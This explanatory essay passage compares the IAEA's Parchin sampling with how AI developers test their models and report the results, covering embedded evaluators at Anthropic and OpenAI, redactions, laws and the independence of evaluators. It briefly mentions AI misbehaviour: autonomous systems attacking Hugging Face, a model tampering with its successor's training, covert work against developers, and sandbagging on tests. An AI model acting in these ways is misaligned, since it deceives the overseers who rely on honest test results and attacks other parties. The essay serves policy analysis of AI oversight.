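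The released version may not be the most important one to test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. It gives the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test.

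### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplied. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

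OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" that September. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

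| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a program rewards a model for successful outputs | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
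| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask Apollo Research to delay publication. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

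Critics thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, who could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce, itself one of the assessors, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

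The limits on conversations could matter a lot, because employees can tell an assessor about a test the company has not mentioned. Iran similarly controls which of its scientists the IAEA may meet. But the assessors can be much more open about these limits than the IAEA was about Parchin. Transluce says it will publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, whereas the terms of the Parchin sampling are still secret after 11 years.

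Transluce's staff were due to start in early December 2026 and Apollo Research's pilot will last four months, so their findings are still to come. METR's reports on Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what a well-placed outsider can add.

### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report estimating that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

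Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, but readers could not see how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was. METR could see this because it had read both versions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

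METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

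METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and wrote that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

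Even METR has had to take some things on trust. When it reviewed another Anthropic report in 2025, it asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that its assessment would depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time. A false answer might have undermined the assessment without METR or its readers noticing.

### Parchin and AI testing, link by link

The table compares the sampling at Parchin with tests that developers run and report themselves, and with the newer arrangements for outside assessors. The last column is simplified because the terms vary by company and assessor.

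| Link | Parchin, 2015 | Developer tests and reports | Embedded assessors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to sample | Spots agreed beforehand; the IAEA says they met its needs | The developer chooses the tests | Assessors choose within a scope agreed with the developer |
| Tools | IAEA kits, cameras and seals | The developer's software, or public tests | Some of the assessors' own tests, on the developer's equipment |
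| Identity of the object tested | Cameras and satellite positioning show the location | The developer states which version it tested | The developer supplies the model |
| Observation | Cameras, and apparently no inspectors in the building | No outsiders | Assessors work on site but see only what the developer permits |
| Custody of results | Sealed samples go to Vienna | Results stay with the developer | Sensitive material generally stays in the developer's secure environment |
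| Independent analysis | The IAEA and its network of laboratories | None, unless the developer invites it | Assessors analyse the data they receive |
| Publication | The IAEA reports the result; the sampling terms stay secret | The developer decides | Assessors write the report; the developer can redact parts of it |

A developer that tests its own model controls every step, whereas at Parchin Iran mainly controlled the swipe sampling and had some say over where the samples were taken. Comparing ordinary self-reporting with Parchin is therefore too generous to developers, even though critics already considered Parchin a poor precedent.

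Embedded assessors spend weeks or months in the building, so they are better able than the IAEA was to notice something unexpected. However, they have more difficulty confirming which model they tested and that the evidence hasn't been altered, because the model, the computers and most of the records belong to the company they are assessing. They could reduce this problem by recording a hash of each model they test and of the results, and keeping copies of the hashes outside the company.

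### What the law requires of developers' reports

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers may run the evaluations themselves, but those that sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice also promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

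Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine these developers for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient.

Under California's frontier AI law, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. New York's law, as amended, is similar.

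Neither the European nor the Californian law makes a developer publish every test it has run.

### Why people rely on developers

Developers usually know their models best and have the computers to test them. OpenAI did the gpt-oss retraining itself because, it argued, few organisations outside the major laboratories had the necessary infrastructure and skill. This is a good reason for developers to run some of the tests, but not for them to choose every test or decide which results to publish. Outsiders could specify the experiment beforehand and receive all the output.

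EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A developer's own staff may find a fault that a less experienced outsider would miss.

Developers can test a model every day during training and stop the run if something looks wrong, while an outside team may need weeks to agree on access. Embedding outside assessors within the company reduces this delay but does not remove it, especially when each new request needs the company's permission.

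Trade secrets are a stronger argument for not publishing everything, because details of how a company trains its models could help its rivals or people who want to do harm. Anthropic gives both reasons. The IAEA handles the same problem with managed access. A company could likewise protect its secrets by showing the evidence to a few trusted outsiders, though the public would have to trust those outsiders, as readers of METR's redacted report do.

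Developers sometimes publish information that is bad for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a lapse that Anthropic itself disclosed. Such a disclosure is more credible than a reassurance because the company had little to gain by inventing it. But outsiders cannot infer from one disclosed lapse how many others a company has missed or not disclosed. The comparison of Iran's cleaned sites had the same limitation.

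Anthropic also gave an instance of Claude access to internal documents and Slack channels and had it check the report for omissions and excessive redactions. Claude's review began by disclosing its conflict of interest and took 24 minutes. A check like this might catch careless omissions with little effort, but Anthropic had built the reviewer and chosen what it could read.

The threat of legal penalties should discourage outright lies, but it is much less useful against a report that contains only true statements and leaves out the most worrying results.

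### How true results can mislead

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations of a certain kind. A test with 50 such conversations has about an 8% chance of finding no misbehaviour. If a developer runs 20 such tests, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will find none. The developer could then publish only that test, in a report that contains no false statements.

A developer can end up with misleadingly favorable test results without intending to deceive anyone. An engineer who gets an alarming result may look for a mistake in the test, fix something and run it again, but check a reassuring result less carefully. After several rounds, the remaining tests will tend to be the ones the model passes. A developer can guard against this by registering its tests before running them and reporting every result, including those from tests it later considers faulty.

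Training can have a similar effect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Outsiders can reduce this problem by using tests the developer has not seen, although the developer may learn what they contain if it can read the questions sent to its servers. OpenAI has in some cases agreed to keep no data from outside tests, which helps if outsiders can trust it to do so.

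Companies also have a commercial reason to favour good results. A poor result may delay a release, and a high ranking may attract customers, as Meta presumably hoped when it advertised its LMArena score. A rival has the opposite incentive, so its tests could expose faults that the developer would prefer to overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. But two companies that expect to test each other again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

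#### Are the outsiders independent?

Having an outsider judge a model instead of its developer helps only if the outsider is willing to deliver bad news. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence as well as its science. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes shared funders and overlapping staff among the organisations that evaluate AI. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

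Some assessors also have financial ties to the companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding it. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

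There are some safeguards. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the result, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot except the use of OpenAI's computers and workspace. METR concluded that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, which suggests that close contact has not made METR uncritical. But Anthropic can presumably choose a different evaluator next time. The IAEA also gets money from states it inspects, but those states contribute on a common scale, and none of them hires the agency for a particular inspection.

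### Where the comparison with a swipe breaks down

A technician with modest training can properly swipe a wall, and the laboratory can measure what is on the cloth without relying on the technician's opinion. In an AI test, collecting a sample and analysing it are not as clearly separate, because how someone runs the test partly determines the result.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably report that it failed, while one who lets it try 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Both reports could be honest. The wording of the task, the tools the model can use and the time it is given can also change the result. Anthropic wrote that designing the scenarios for its 2025 tests involved "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", according to VentureBeat.

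Unlike nuclear traces at a site, the model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for cases where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Some outside testers therefore ask to read a model's chain of thought, which may show that it recognised the test but may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

People can agree on the data and still reach different results when they analyze it. METR estimated in its main analysis that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The IAEA's laboratories can also disagree about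 a particle, but they measure a physical quantity with instruments they can calibrate. Cotra argues that nobody has a comparably settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

These differences make AI tests run by developers less trustworthy than samples collected by the inspected party. A developer's engineer makes many decisions, most of which never appear in the published report, while an Iranian technician who followed the IAEA's instructions had few to make.

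AI tests are easier to check than sanitized nuclear sites in one respect. Inspectors cannot sample the walls that Iran replaced at Parchin, but anyone with access to a stored model can test it again and may find something the developer missed. This works only if the developer has kept the version it tested and the instructions and filters used with that version. Governments could require developers to keep all of these and to record each test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it.

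Most leading AI developers are companies subject to national law, whereas Iran is a sovereign state that could have refused the sampling altogether. A government can order a company to admit inspectors, compel its employees to testify and fine it for obstruction, so it has less reason than the IAEA had to compromise by letting the inspected party collect the evidence.

For now, METR and the other embedded assessors work under voluntary agreements with the companies. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. People cite bank supervisors and the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, whom Bak-Coleman mentions, as precedents, but these have more authority because they represent public regulators. Even the IAEA had a binding safeguards agreement with Iran, although the agreement did not guarantee access to Parchin.

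National regulators also cannot compel foreign companies to open their models to inspection. An American regulator, for example, could demand access to OpenAI's models but not to a Chinese company's. If governments agreed to limit AI development and wanted to check one another's compliance, their inspectors would have to negotiate access with sovereign states, as the IAEA did at Parchin.
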